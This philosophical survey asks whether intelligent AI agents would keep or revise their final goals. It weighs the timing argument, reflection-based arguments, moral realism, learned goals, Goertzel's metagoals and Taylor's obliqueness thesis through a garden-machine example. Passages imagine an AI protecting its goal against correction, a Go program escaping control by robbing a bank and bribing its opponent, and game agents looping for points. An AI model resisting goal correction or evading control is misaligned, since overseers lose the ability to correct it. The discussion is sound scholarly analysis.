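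Many philosophers accept that an agent can satisfy reason by giving up a goal. Suppose a guest at a party intends to catch the last train and believes she must leave by eleven to catch it, but does not intend to leave by then. On the "wide-scope" view, reason forbids only this combination. She can resolve it by deciding to leave by eleven, giving up on the train, or ceasing to believe that she must leave by then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* reports the objection that dropping the belief seems less rational than the other two options. The wide-scope view makes it easier to see how dropping a goal could be rational, but it does not settle whether an agent may arrange in advance to lose a goal it still has.

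In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan and colleagues argue that dropping a goal is not instrumentally irrational. They do not predict that AIs will drop their goals. On the LessWrong page of the same name that introduced the paper, Southan grants that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and so is usually instrumentally rational.

Southan also thinks people may have reasons to protect their goals that an AI would lack. Gandhi, who believes murder is wrong, may have a moral reason to refuse a pill that would make him a murderer. People also have a self-interested reason to keep a goal if their lives would be worse without it. But a superintelligence might have no moral beliefs or well-being, and a general argument about rational agents cannot depend on its having them.

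### Marian and the blue wall

Critics replied that Southan and colleagues were looking for the mistake at the wrong time. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. On the first day, she can press a button that will preserve this goal. She doesn't press it, even though she knows that she will then lose the goal and never finish the wall.

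According to the timing argument, Marian is never irrational. She paints on the first day, and on the second she no longer has any reason to continue. But when she decided not to press the button, she still wanted a blue wall and knew she would not get one without pressing it. She therefore failed to take a necessary means to a goal she had at that moment.

Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and call it the "delay objection". They agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures that it will later lack the means to its goal. If Marian threw away her only brush on the first day, she would still want a blue wall on the second and be unable to paint it. They make an exception when she loses the goal itself. The wall remains unfinished, but by then finishing it is no longer her goal, so she never fails to achieve a goal while she has it.

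The critics answer that failing to achieve a goal does not make someone irrational, since a painter could do everything right and still lose the wall to an earthquake. If Marian makes a mistake, it is neglecting a means that she knows is necessary. She does this on the first day, whether she throws away the brush or ignores the button.

The exception also seems to permit too much. Suppose Marian takes a drug on the first evening that she knows will kill her in her sleep. She will not fail to achieve any goal while she has it, because she will have no goals on the second day. If that excuses her for losing the goal, it seems to excuse her for dying too, even though she obviously needs to stay alive to finish a two-day job. Southan and colleagues could accept this, but their argument would then count against much more than goal preservation. The delay objection seems correct for someone who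 wants the wall to be blue, as Marian apparently does.

### Which goal scores the future

Comparing two ways of scoring a plan makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose the garden machine plans two years ahead and counts both years equally. It can keep growing tomatoes, or it can change its goal after the first year to growing beans or nettles. It expects 0.8 of the best possible crop from tomatoes or beans, and 1 from nettles because they grow anywhere. It could score both years by today's goal, as the realistic agent does, or score each year by the goal it holds that year, as the hedonistic agent does.

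| Plan | Scored by today's goal | Scored by the goal held each year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep growing tomatoes | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Change to beans | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Change to nettles | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 |

If the machine scores both years by today's goal, it will keep growing tomatoes. If it scores each year by the goal it holds then, it has no reason to prefer tomatoes to beans, and it would rather change to nettles.

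Several critics concluded that the timing argument must assume either the second way of scoring or an agent that plans only one step ahead. Southan denies that it needs either assumption. He suggests that an agent might evaluate the future by its current goal and still treat any failure of that goal as irrelevant once it no longer has the goal.

Southan's suggestion is difficult to turn into a score that leaves the agent free to keep its goal or change it. If the machine counts only the tomatoes it grows while it still wants tomatoes, keeping its goal scores 1.6 and changing to beans scores 0.8, so it keeps the goal. If it instead counts only how far it falls short of a perfect tomato crop while it wants one, keeping the goal means a shortfall of 0.2 in each of two years, while changing means a shortfall in only one, so it should change. Southan's claim fits better with a yes-or-no rule about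 required means than with an agent that tries to maximise anything. It does not affect the theorem about realistic agents, because such an agent maximises a score by definition.

The remaining question is whether having a goal includes wanting it achieved even after one no longer holds it. Human wants differ on this. A father who learns that an illness will soon make him indifferent to his daughter might put money in trust for her education now, because he wants her to go to school whether or not he still cares about it later. But someone who plans to have soup for lunch doesn't mind missing it if she has lost her appetite by noon, because she wanted to eat it only if she still felt like it then.

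Omohundro and Bostrom seem to have goals like the father's in mind. A goal stated in kilograms of tomatoes is also of this kind, since it is not about what the machine will want next year. Southan defines a goal more broadly, as an end an agent intends to bring about, and warns against assuming that a superintelligence would care about things as people do. One critic objected that a goal without the force of a desire is hardly a goal, and compared it to telling the boss that you have the goal of finishing a report but no desire to finish it. Southan agreed that this was the point that needed more work.

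If a capable AI could have goals like the wish for soup, intelligence alone would not ensure that its goals lasted, though the AI might usually keep them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires and finds that instrumental rationality favours choices that preserve those desires. This bias is compatible with Southan's claim that reason permits an agent to give up a goal.

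Thorstad draws a distinction, which also bears on prediction, between what would help an agent achieve a goal and what the agent will pursue. The two may differ because most agents have several goals. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. His subject is the pursuit of power, but the distinction applies to goal preservation too. A garden machine with the goal of growing tomatoes might let the household change that goal to beans if it also had the goal of leaving the household the final say over its code.

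Southan accepted that there may be other reasons to expect AIs to protect their goals. One critic argued that developers will probably build AIs that do this, because people roughly do it, current AIs seem to do it a little, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that don't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it relies on more assumptions than Omohundro and Bostrom might like, and would not apply to a superintelligence radically unlike people or current AIs.

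## The view that better understanding changes goals

Even if an agent could drop its goal without any mistake in reasoning, it might never have a reason to. Several philosophers think learning could give it one. Suppose the garden machine, after years of studying soil and weather, begins to study the family it works for. It learns that they eat a tenth of its tomatoes and let the rest rot. A human gardener who found this out would probably plant something else.

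To change its final goal in this way, the machine would need the ability to reconsider the goal and a motive to change it. Philosophers who expect understanding to change goals make a good case that a superintelligence would be able to reconsider its goal, but they disagree about where the motive would come from.

### Intelligence that includes reflection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn about superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. General intelligence is the kind people have, and a superintelligence would have more of it. Instrumental intelligence is only skill at finding means to a given goal. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

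1. An AI could escape human control only if it had general intelligence.
2. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them, since people do both.
3. The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, is true only of instrumental intelligence.
4. So the standard warning, which needs both an uncontrollable AI and the orthogonality thesis, relies on two different kinds of intelligence and fails.

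In support of the first premise, Müller and Cannon point out that a chess program with no information beyond the board is no threat to humanity, and that it would have to consider the world around the game to become one. They imagine a vastly improved Go program, "AlphaGo+++", that realises it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. They ask why such a program could never come to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Any line between thoughts about how to win and thoughts about whether winning matters most seems arbitrary to them.

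Their examples of people stepping back from a goal are less helpful. A general withdraws from a battle to win the war, and an adult lets a child win at chess so that both can enjoy the game. Each gives up a smaller goal for a larger one they already had, so neither example shows how someone could come to reject the larger goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because by definition it would be better than people at ethical reasoning too. He leaves open how often it would reflect on them, but he expects it to revise its final goal rarely or never, except in special interactions with other agents, such as those Miller and colleagues describe. Like Omohundro, he thinks it would judge any new goal by its current one.

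Häggström also distinguishes two ways in which a thought could be accessible to AlphaGo+++. The program might be able to consider whether a claim is true, or it might also be able to conclude that it is. It could consider any claim that people can, but greater intelligence would make it less likely to accept a false one, such as that the moon consists of green cheese. The claim that killing everyone has negative utility is also false if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go and the number of wins stays the same, so the program's intelligence would lead it to reject that claim.

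This reply assumes that words such as "better" have no meaning for the AI apart from its own goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip AI couldn't set aside its narrow interest and choose a worthier goal. Häggström answered that an AI that did so must have had a different goal from the start, something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending.

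### Ability without a motive

Müller and Cannon's argument has a gap even if "better" has an objective meaning. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, accepts that a superintelligence might work out what it ought to do better than anyone else, and write excellent ethics papers. It might still not want to do what it ought to do. If it judges every change by its present goal, it can revise that goal but usually has no motive to.

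The argument from general intelligence therefore shows that an agent can reflect on its goals, and perhaps that every agent with that kind of intelligence can. The agent has a motive to do so only if it also cares about something that its goal conflicts with. People usually do, and Müller and Cannon note that we often reflect on our goals when two of them conflict. For example, a gardener who wants tomatoes but also hates waste may reconsider how many to grow. A machine that wanted only tomatoes could understand the waste just as well and still have no reason to grow fewer.

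Dung offers two explanations of why people revise their final goals even though a superintelligence might not. The first is that our true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. This seems strained, since it would mean that someone who leaves politics to look after her family has changed only her means of satisfying such drives. The second, that intelligence and goals may be independent in AI systems but not in people, is more plausible. Häggström, like Bostrom, thinks that people change their goals partly because they don't know clearly what they want.

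The distinction between ability and motive also applies to a shorter argument by two professors, Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen. Blackman, in *Existentialist Risk*, a podcast episode with both of them, summarises it roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who creates an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, also gives it the intellectual capacity needed for freedom.
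2. That freedom includes the freedom to reject the values its makers gave it.
3. So people cannot align its moral values with their own.

If alignment means a permanent guarantee, the conclusion follows from the premises. But a woman who is free to reject her parents' religion may still practise it all her life. To predict that an AI would reject its values, we need to know why it would want to. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that an AI might have specific reasons not to endorse its current goals if people controlled it by overly coercive means. This could move an AI that cared about how people treated it, but an AI that cared only about growing tomatoes would object to coercion only if it reduced the crop.

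### Whether a goal needs a justification

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, tries to derive the motive from understanding itself. He objects that the usual case for goal preservation treats what an agent wants as entirely separate from what it believes. One of his objections is that new knowledge can change what the words of a goal mean to the agent. He grants that it is speculative how far the meaning would shift, and adds a second argument that he considers incontrovertible:

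1. An AI with general intelligence would have a general understanding of the world, including its own constitution and history.
2. It would therefore understand what goals are, and know that a goal has no force unless some value or principle supports it.
3. It would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it in light of the values it recognised.
4. Which values it recognised would depend on its understanding, and this would develop as it learned.
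5. So it might well change the final goal that its makers gave it.

Philosophers disagree about whether values exist in the objective world or come from reason, evolution or the individual's own will. Totschnig expects that, on any of these accounts, an AI will change its original goal once it finds values in the relevant source. He calls an agent that determines its own final goal "fully autonomous", following Kant's idea of giving oneself the law.

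Totschnig thinks people sometimes have this kind of autonomy. Someone who abandons a political cause and devotes herself to her family may have changed her mind about where value comes from. His opponents would say she never had a single final goal, only a mix of instincts and social influences that led her to want different things at different times. Totschnig accepts that this is probably true of some people who make such a change, but not all of them.

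His second and third premises are the doubtful ones. If the garden machine grows tomatoes because it values feeding the family, then feeding the family was its final goal, and the discovery behind the shed changes only the means. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) describes such a system, which has a utility function for paperclips and a higher one for serving humanity. Once the system judges that the world has enough paperclips, the higher function leads it to make something else. Dennis expects Totschnig to deny that this is full autonomy, because the higher function stays the same. She is less sure, since many people would call such flexible behaviour fully autonomous.

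If growing tomatoes is the machine's final goal, it could learn that no principle supports growing them and still have no motive to stop. To change goals, it would also need a reason to prefer another one. If values come only from the individual's will, growing tomatoes is as good a goal as any. People don't always need a justification for their deepest attachments either. A mother who learns that natural selection explains her love for her son does not usually conclude that she should love him less.

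Totschnig could reply that a machine this indifferent to reasons would lack general intelligence. But the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe chooses its actions by predicting outcomes and scoring them, without considering whether its goal is valid. Totschnig would need to show that such an agent could not become generally intelligent. Dennis, too, finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence with a completely rigid notion of a paperclip, but she doubts that this proves none could exist. Totschnig's argument works best for agents that, like many people, want their goals to be justified, but it doesn't show that every intelligent agent must want this.

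Dennis nevertheless expects that people will build AIs that change their utility functions. No agent can have a perfect model of the world, so one that would never knowingly alter its goal might do so by mistake, without having learned that the goal was wrong. Many practical systems also don't search for the best action. They may settle for one that is good enough, or avoid a risky one even when its expected score is higher. The argument that an agent would never choose to change its utility function is weaker for these systems.

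### Moral knowledge as a motive

Objective moral facts, if there are any, might give an agent a motive that does not depend on its present goal. Häggström says this would require three things: moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls these claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. But he concedes that if it is true, most of his reasoning fails and a paperclip AI would probably give up its goal. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

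Häggström's third claim resembles moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. These figures do not show how many held both views, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

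He also argues that internalism would not make an AI behave morally. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and never feel the slightest inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist. They deny only that her moral judgements are sincere, because a sincere judgement would motivate her. Similarly, if a superintelligence declared killing wrong and then killed everyone, they could say that it had used the word "wrong" without making a genuine moral judgement.

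Internalism is thus a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, but the Tall Order depends on a prediction about what moral knowledge will cause an agent to do. Many internalists also limit their claim to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might not meet that condition.

According to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, the philosopher David Pearce thinks that pain and pleasure reveal what is good and bad, so any advanced AI that could introspect on its own pain and pleasure would discover the moral facts. Pain also motivates whoever feels it, which would help explain why an AI that knew these facts would care about them. But this argument applies only to AIs that can feel pain, and an agent can want its own pain to stop without caring about anyone else's.

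### Goals that an agent has to learn

An agent whose makers left its goal partly open has a reason to investigate what the goal is. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks that most superintelligences would be in this position:

1. People cannot write out a final goal of any real complexity in advance.
2. A superintelligence with such a goal must therefore learn what the goal is.
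3. Learning a final goal means reasoning about it, by making possible versions of the goal fit together with the agent's beliefs and plans.
4. So what the agent ends up pursuing will depend on its reasoning.

Even the goal of making as many paperclips as possible is less definite than it sounds. Petersen asks whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. He also asks whether something is still a paperclip if the machine has used up all the paper, and all the people who might clip it, to make more paperclips.

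Petersen uses the name "Hume's dilemma" for an old objection to the idea that an agent can learn a final goal. If the agent changes its final goal for a reason, it must be judging the goal by some deeper standard, and that standard was its final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. Petersen replies that coherence can serve as the standard, because it is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal. For example, an agent whose goal both requires and forbids very small paperclips has to revise it somehow. He also doubts that we can always distinguish finding out what our final goal is from finding means to a vaguer one. When Scrooge comes to value warmth and company over money, we could say that he had wanted happiness all along, but a goal that vague would hardly have guided him.

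One design for learning a goal, which Bostrom discusses, gives the agent several candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and so on. From the evidence, it estimates the probability p of each being the right one, and it scores an outcome w by the weighted average

U(w) = p₁U₁(w) + p₂U₂(w) + …

Suppose the garden machine doesn't know whether the family wants weight or flavour. Variety A scores 1 for weight and 0.2 for flavour, while variety B scores 0.6 and 0.8. At first the machine assigns a probability of 0.7 to the family wanting weight.

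| | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight has probability 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76 | 0.42 + 0.24 = 0.66 |
| Weight has probability 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36 | 0.12 + 0.64 = 0.76 |

The machine first plants A. Then it sees the family throwing away large, watery tomatoes, lowers the probability that weight is the right goal to 0.2, and plants B. Better understanding has changed what the machine pursues, and it had a motive to change because it aimed to serve whichever utility function was right. But its rule for deciding which function is right stayed the same. Petersen calls it a mystery how designers could specify that rule in detail. Someone who regards the rule as the machine's real final goal will say that the machine only learned more about a goal it already had, though the change still makes a large practical difference to the family.

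Petersen's argument is convincing for an agent that has an open goal and keeps treating it as open. Armstrong's warning about agents that learn their values applies here, because a machine that already cared somewhat about weight might avoid evidence in favour of flavour. Petersen also recognises that a simple goal might need no learning, such as making paperclips whose exact alloy, shape and size the designers have specified. He admits that a superintelligence with this goal would still be very dangerous.

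Petersen goes on to argue that a superintelligence that learned a complex goal would probably become ethical. He starts from the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. In her version, Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel, so she might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so the agent will also want its descendants to share its goals. It will then see that its makers directed it towards their goals in the same way, and will take those goals into account. Since its makers' goals are just as entangled with other people's, it will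 end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is probably what ethical reasoning is.

The step back to the makers is the weakest. An agent directs its descendants because this serves its present goal, but carrying out its makers' intentions serves that goal only if the goal already refers to them. Many people know that natural selection favoured desires that led to more children, yet choose to have none. Petersen mentions an objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks a perfectly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

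### Whether some abilities require certain goals

A superintelligence might also have sensible goals because it could not have become intelligent without them. Dung thinks the right way to attack the orthogonality thesis is to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a case of this kind. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It therefore calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic.

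The claim is plausible for animals and people, but engineers do not have to produce intelligence in the same way. Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers define. A system can become very good at earning almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some video-game systems, for example, have learned to collect points skilfully by moving in circles forever. If we treat the reward as the system's goal, its skill and its goal seem independent. Dung acknowledges that this may not hold for systems trained in other ways. He also leaves open whether such varied rewards could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

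Goals that change through learning might still become permanent. At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström pictures an agent's goal as a point moving through a space of possible goals, and asks where it could come to rest. He associates the orthogonality thesis with one extreme, where the goal could settle almost anywhere. If the Tall Order were true, the goal could settle only on the one that morality prescribes, and an AI that had given up tomatoes for that goal would presumably keep it. There might instead be a moderate number of resting places, and designers would then need to start the AI close enough to a good one for its learning to lead there. It is also possible that the goal would never settle.

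## The view that a fixed goal limits intelligence

Some people think that an agent unable to change its final goal would be less intelligent. On this view, minds become more capable partly by revising their goals. A girl who takes up the piano to please her mother may come to love music for its own sake, and play far better than if pleasing her mother had remained her only reason. A garden machine whose only goal is always to grow tomatoes might miss whatever it would have learned by adopting a different goal.

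But an agent with a fixed final goal can still change its instrumental goals. Showing that a fixed final goal limits intelligence requires finding an ability that an agent can gain only by changing that goal.

### Goertzel's open-ended minds

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), the AI researcher Goertzel expects advanced AI systems to be "open-ended intelligences". Such systems balance a drive for individuation, which preserves their existence and identity, with a drive for self-transcendence, which turns them into something their earlier versions could not have understood. Goertzel thinks much creativity comes from the tension between these drives. He regards any worthwhile design, including its goals, as a starting point that the system will rewrite.

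He asserts this without arguing that a mind with a permanent goal would be less creative. Most of his paper is about how a system could rewrite itself freely without its goals changing too fast. He doubts that unchangeable code would work, because the system could use its adaptable parts to get around it, or bribe someone to alter it. He would instead give the system "metagoals", goals about how to manage its goals.

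Under a goal-stability metagoal, each change of goal must be smaller than the one before. Let G(t) be the system's goals at time t, N a fixed interval, and d a measure of how much two sets of goals differ. The system must try to ensure that

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N))

for some c below 1. Under moderated goal evolution, the goals can keep changing, but only at a limited pace. In one version, they can move by at most k in each interval:

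d(G(t+N), G(t)) ≤ k.

Goertzel gives no figures, so suppose that the garden machine's goal can range from 0 (only tomatoes) to 1 (only beans). The goal starts at 0 and moves towards beans as fast as the metagoal allows, with a first move of 0.1. Let c be 0.5 and k be 0.1.

| Intervals | Furthest position under goal stability | Furthest position under moderated evolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
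| 2 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.194 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1 |

Under goal stability, the machine never gets past 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. If c were 0.9, the limit would be 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and the machine could still satisfy its metagoal after its goal had shifted almost entirely to beans. Moderated evolution limits only how fast the goal changes, so the machine can end up with any goal if it has enough time. In more elaborate versions of both designs, the metagoal and the measure d can also change, within similar limits.

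Goertzel uses theorems about fixed points, the points that a rule leaves unchanged, to argue that such a system would settle into a steady pattern. The contraction mapping theorem applies to a rule that always reduces the distance between any two points to at most some constant fraction (below 1) of what it was. Repeating such a rule leads towards the same fixed point from every start. For example, repeating "halve the number and add 2" takes 0 to 2, 3, 3.5 and 10 to 7, 5.5, with both sequences approaching 4. In Goertzel's argument, the points are probability distributions over the system's possible states, and the rule is how those distributions change over a long period. At the fixed point, the goals still fluctuate slightly because events in the world keep disturbing them.

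Goertzel only sketches the proof, and the sketch has a gap. The metagoal limits how far one machine's goal moves over time, but the theorem requires machines that start with different goals to become more alike. One machine could settle on tomatoes and another on beans, each changing less and less, without their goals becoming more alike. Goertzel lists this possibility among the ways his argument could fail, along with strong outside disturbances and a metagoal with too little influence.

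For moderated evolution, he also uses Schauder's theorem, which doesn't require distances to shrink. It guarantees a fixed point under three conditions, which he interprets roughly as follows:

- The system stays within a limited range of possible states.
- A mixture of two workable patterns of behaviour is also workable.
- Small changes in the system lead to small changes later.

The theorem doesn't provide a quick way to find the fixed point. The system might have to search for it by simulating many variants of itself, so Goertzel thinks this design suits minds with far more computing power than people have.

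Both designs are for systems that keep improving, so Goertzel evidently doesn't think a stable goal rules out growth. But he expects the step-by-step method to seem too constraining as systems become more intelligent. He suggests a hybrid that keeps its goals stable when the effects of changing them are too uncertain, and relaxes the limits when it has done poorly at achieving its goals for a long time. If the climate became too cold for tomatoes, a garden machine of this kind might switch to growing cabbages. It would then achieve its goal more often without having become more intelligent, because the new goal would be easier.

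### Whether discovery needs new goals

A superhuman AI might need to keep making discoveries, and one might naturally suppose that a fixed goal would eventually stop it. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that people accumulate knowledge and technology by endless invention, so a system that outdoes everyone at a wide range of tasks must be able to do the same.

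The paper, from Google DeepMind, defines open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a series of items, such as designs or strategies. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and let E be the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

Novelty: for any t and any T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

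Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

An open-ended series always has something harder to predict further on, but seeing more of the series makes any given item easier to predict. A television showing random static fails the test for novelty because the observer soon learns all there is to learn about it. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels fails the test for learnability because earlier channels give no clue to the next. Whether a series is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse couldn't learn from them and a vastly knowledgeable alien wouldn't find them new.

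This definition doesn't require the system's final goal to change. Hughes and colleagues give AlphaGo as one example, a program that learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level. Its goal throughout training was to win at Go, yet it kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and that they could learn from.

A fixed goal can require broad knowledge of the world. Growing tomatoes, for example, can draw on chemistry, weather forecasting and the politics of water rights. So even if AlphaGo's goal limited its intelligence, since its discoveries were all about one game, a different goal could be just as fixed without being so narrow. In another of the paper's examples, an agent called AdA learned to solve tasks drawn from 25 billion variants in a simulated world, and new abilities became rarer after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited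 variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network, and don't mention a fixed goal as a cause.

Better support for the view comes from POET, a system that trains many agents, each in its own simulated environment, while the environments also change. It occasionally moves an agent into a different environment. Some agents eventually solved problems that agents trained directly on those problems could not, because they built on skills learned in other environments. This suggests that an agent that only does what seems to lead to its goal can miss the best way to achieve it. A garden machine might never learn to graft plants if it only tried things that seemed likely to produce more tomatoes.

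However, a machine with a fixed goal can learn this lesson too. If experience shows that detours often help, it can set aside a tenth of the garden for whatever it understands least, even if it doesn't know which experiment will be useful. POET changed what its agents practised while following a fixed procedure for choosing and changing the environments. The piano example is different if the girl practises so hard only because she loves music. A person may need to love music to keep practising for ten years, but an AI has no obvious need for the same motive.

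Hughes and colleagues say that, in practice, nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended. A system exploring all of mathematics might spend its time on obscure theorems if it had no direction, but might stop finding anything surprising if it had too much. Designers may therefore have to give up some discovery to gain control, but this doesn't show that every possible design would require that tradeoff.

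A philosophical argument for a necessary cost draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who uses the term "universal explainer" for a mind that can understand anything that can be understood. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes how such minds make progress by guessing at explanations and criticising them. People who apply this to AI argue roughly as follows:

1. A mind that can create any explanation must be able to criticise any of its ideas, since an idea that it cannot criticise may contain an error that it can never correct.
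2. Its goals are among its ideas.
3. So it must be able to criticise its goals, and through criticism it will tend to improve them.

On this view, a mind gets its first goals from inborn tendencies but can later change them. For example, someone with a natural fear of heights can learn to enjoy skydiving.

Like Müller and Cannon's argument about reflection, this one shows at most that a mind can consider objections to its goal, not that it has a motive to act on them. Keeping its goal also needn't make the garden machine's explanations worse. Protecting a false belief about soil from criticism would make the machine worse at understanding soil, because the belief leads to false predictions. The goal of growing tomatoes doesn't predict anything, so keeping it introduces no such error. Deutsch's supporters could answer that a goal can be mistaken as a belief can, but they would then need something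 like the objective moral facts that Häggström doubts would motivate an AI.

### Land's claim about competition

The philosopher Nick Land argues that any AI devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete one that serves some other goal. He thinks the instrumental drives Omohundro described, such as acquiring resources and improving oneself, are the only final goals that matter. In his view, nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating an instrumental one, and a superintelligence would have no reason to stay devoted to a goal like making paperclips.

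Suppose two machines start with equal resources, and whatever they invest in self-improvement grows by 50% a year. The first invests everything. The second spends a tenth of its resources each year on growing tomatoes and invests the rest, so its resources grow by only 35% a year (0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35). After ten years, the first has nearly three times as much as the second.

But the tomato machine could delay growing tomatoes. Suppose it values each year's tomatoes at 0.9 times the previous year's. While its resources grow by 50% a year, investing enough to grow one crate now for another year is worth 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 crates. So, like its rival, it puts everything into self-improvement, and the two stay level. If growth later slows to 5% a year, waiting is worth only 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 crates, so the machine starts to grow tomatoes and falls behind.

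A machine that cares about something besides intelligence loses the competition only if it diverts resources to that goal while the competition is still going on. A patient machine can put this off for a long time. The competition might also end, for instance if one government or AI became powerful enough to stop it. Land's argument gives some reason to expect ambitious, patient goals to outlast modest or impatient ones. It doesn't show that permanence is a handicap, because the machine he expects to win also has a permanent goal of thinking better.

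### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

*The Obliqueness Thesis* (Taylor, 2024) credits Land with inspiring many of its arguments but reaches a more moderate conclusion. Taylor rejects the claim that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases, which she calls the "diagonality thesis". She also rejects Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than achieving that goal. In her view, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. She guesses that the relationship between intelligence and values is only about 3 degrees away from diagonal, though she admits that it's unclear what this number would measure.

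Her argument from coherence bears most directly on intelligence. A limited mind in a complicated world can't do nearly enough computation to make its beliefs and preferences perfectly consistent, so they will usually be inconsistent. Like Omohundro, Taylor expects a very intelligent agent to remove most of its inconsistencies, and she argues that keeping badly inconsistent values would limit an agent's intelligence. This does seem to be a real limitation, but it doesn't apply to an agent with a consistent goal, such as a machine that tries to get as many kilograms of tomatoes as possible.

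Taylor also uses logical induction as a model. This algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, using a market in which a growing number of programs bet on the statements. For statements that can never be proved or refuted, the final probabilities could take many different values, which counts against diagonality. But the probabilities keep changing along the way to fit better with those of other statements, which counts against a clean separation between beliefs that change with thought and values that don't. If an AI judged how good outcomes were in the same way, its values would change as it thought. It would in effect be treating its goal as an unsolved problem, though a simple goal such as weighing tomatoes would leave much less to work out.

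Taylor adds that observers cannot always tell an agent's beliefs from its values. Suppose one machine treats wet and dry summers as equally likely and gives the crop equal weight in either. Another treats a wet summer as twice as likely as a dry one, but gives the crop half as much weight if the summer is wet. For a plan that yields w in a wet summer and d in a dry one, the first machine's score is (w + d)/2. The second's is (2/3)(w/2) + (1/3)d = (w + d)/3. The second score is always two-thirds of the first, so both machines choose the same plan. Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, we should expect it to change values as well. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, and it does little to show that a goal will change, because the machines may still store beliefs and values in separate parts of their code even if an observer cannot tell them apart.

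Yudkowsky's main argument for orthogonality, which Taylor discusses, suggests that curiosity can serve almost any long-term goal. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would presumably study metallurgy, build better factories and pay for research with no obvious connection to paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have the same reasons to do this. Taylor basically accepts the argument, but notes that it replaces a strange goal with a strange belief, since more intelligent people would come to different conclusions about what the aliens would really pay for.

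Taylor's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely, so even if it is right, it doesn't establish that every permanent goal limits intelligence. She rejects diagonality because the standard theories of ideal rationality don't specify a utility function. An ideally rational agent could therefore have an unchanging goal, though designers might find some goals much harder to combine with great intelligence than others.

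### Why training would produce a fixed goal

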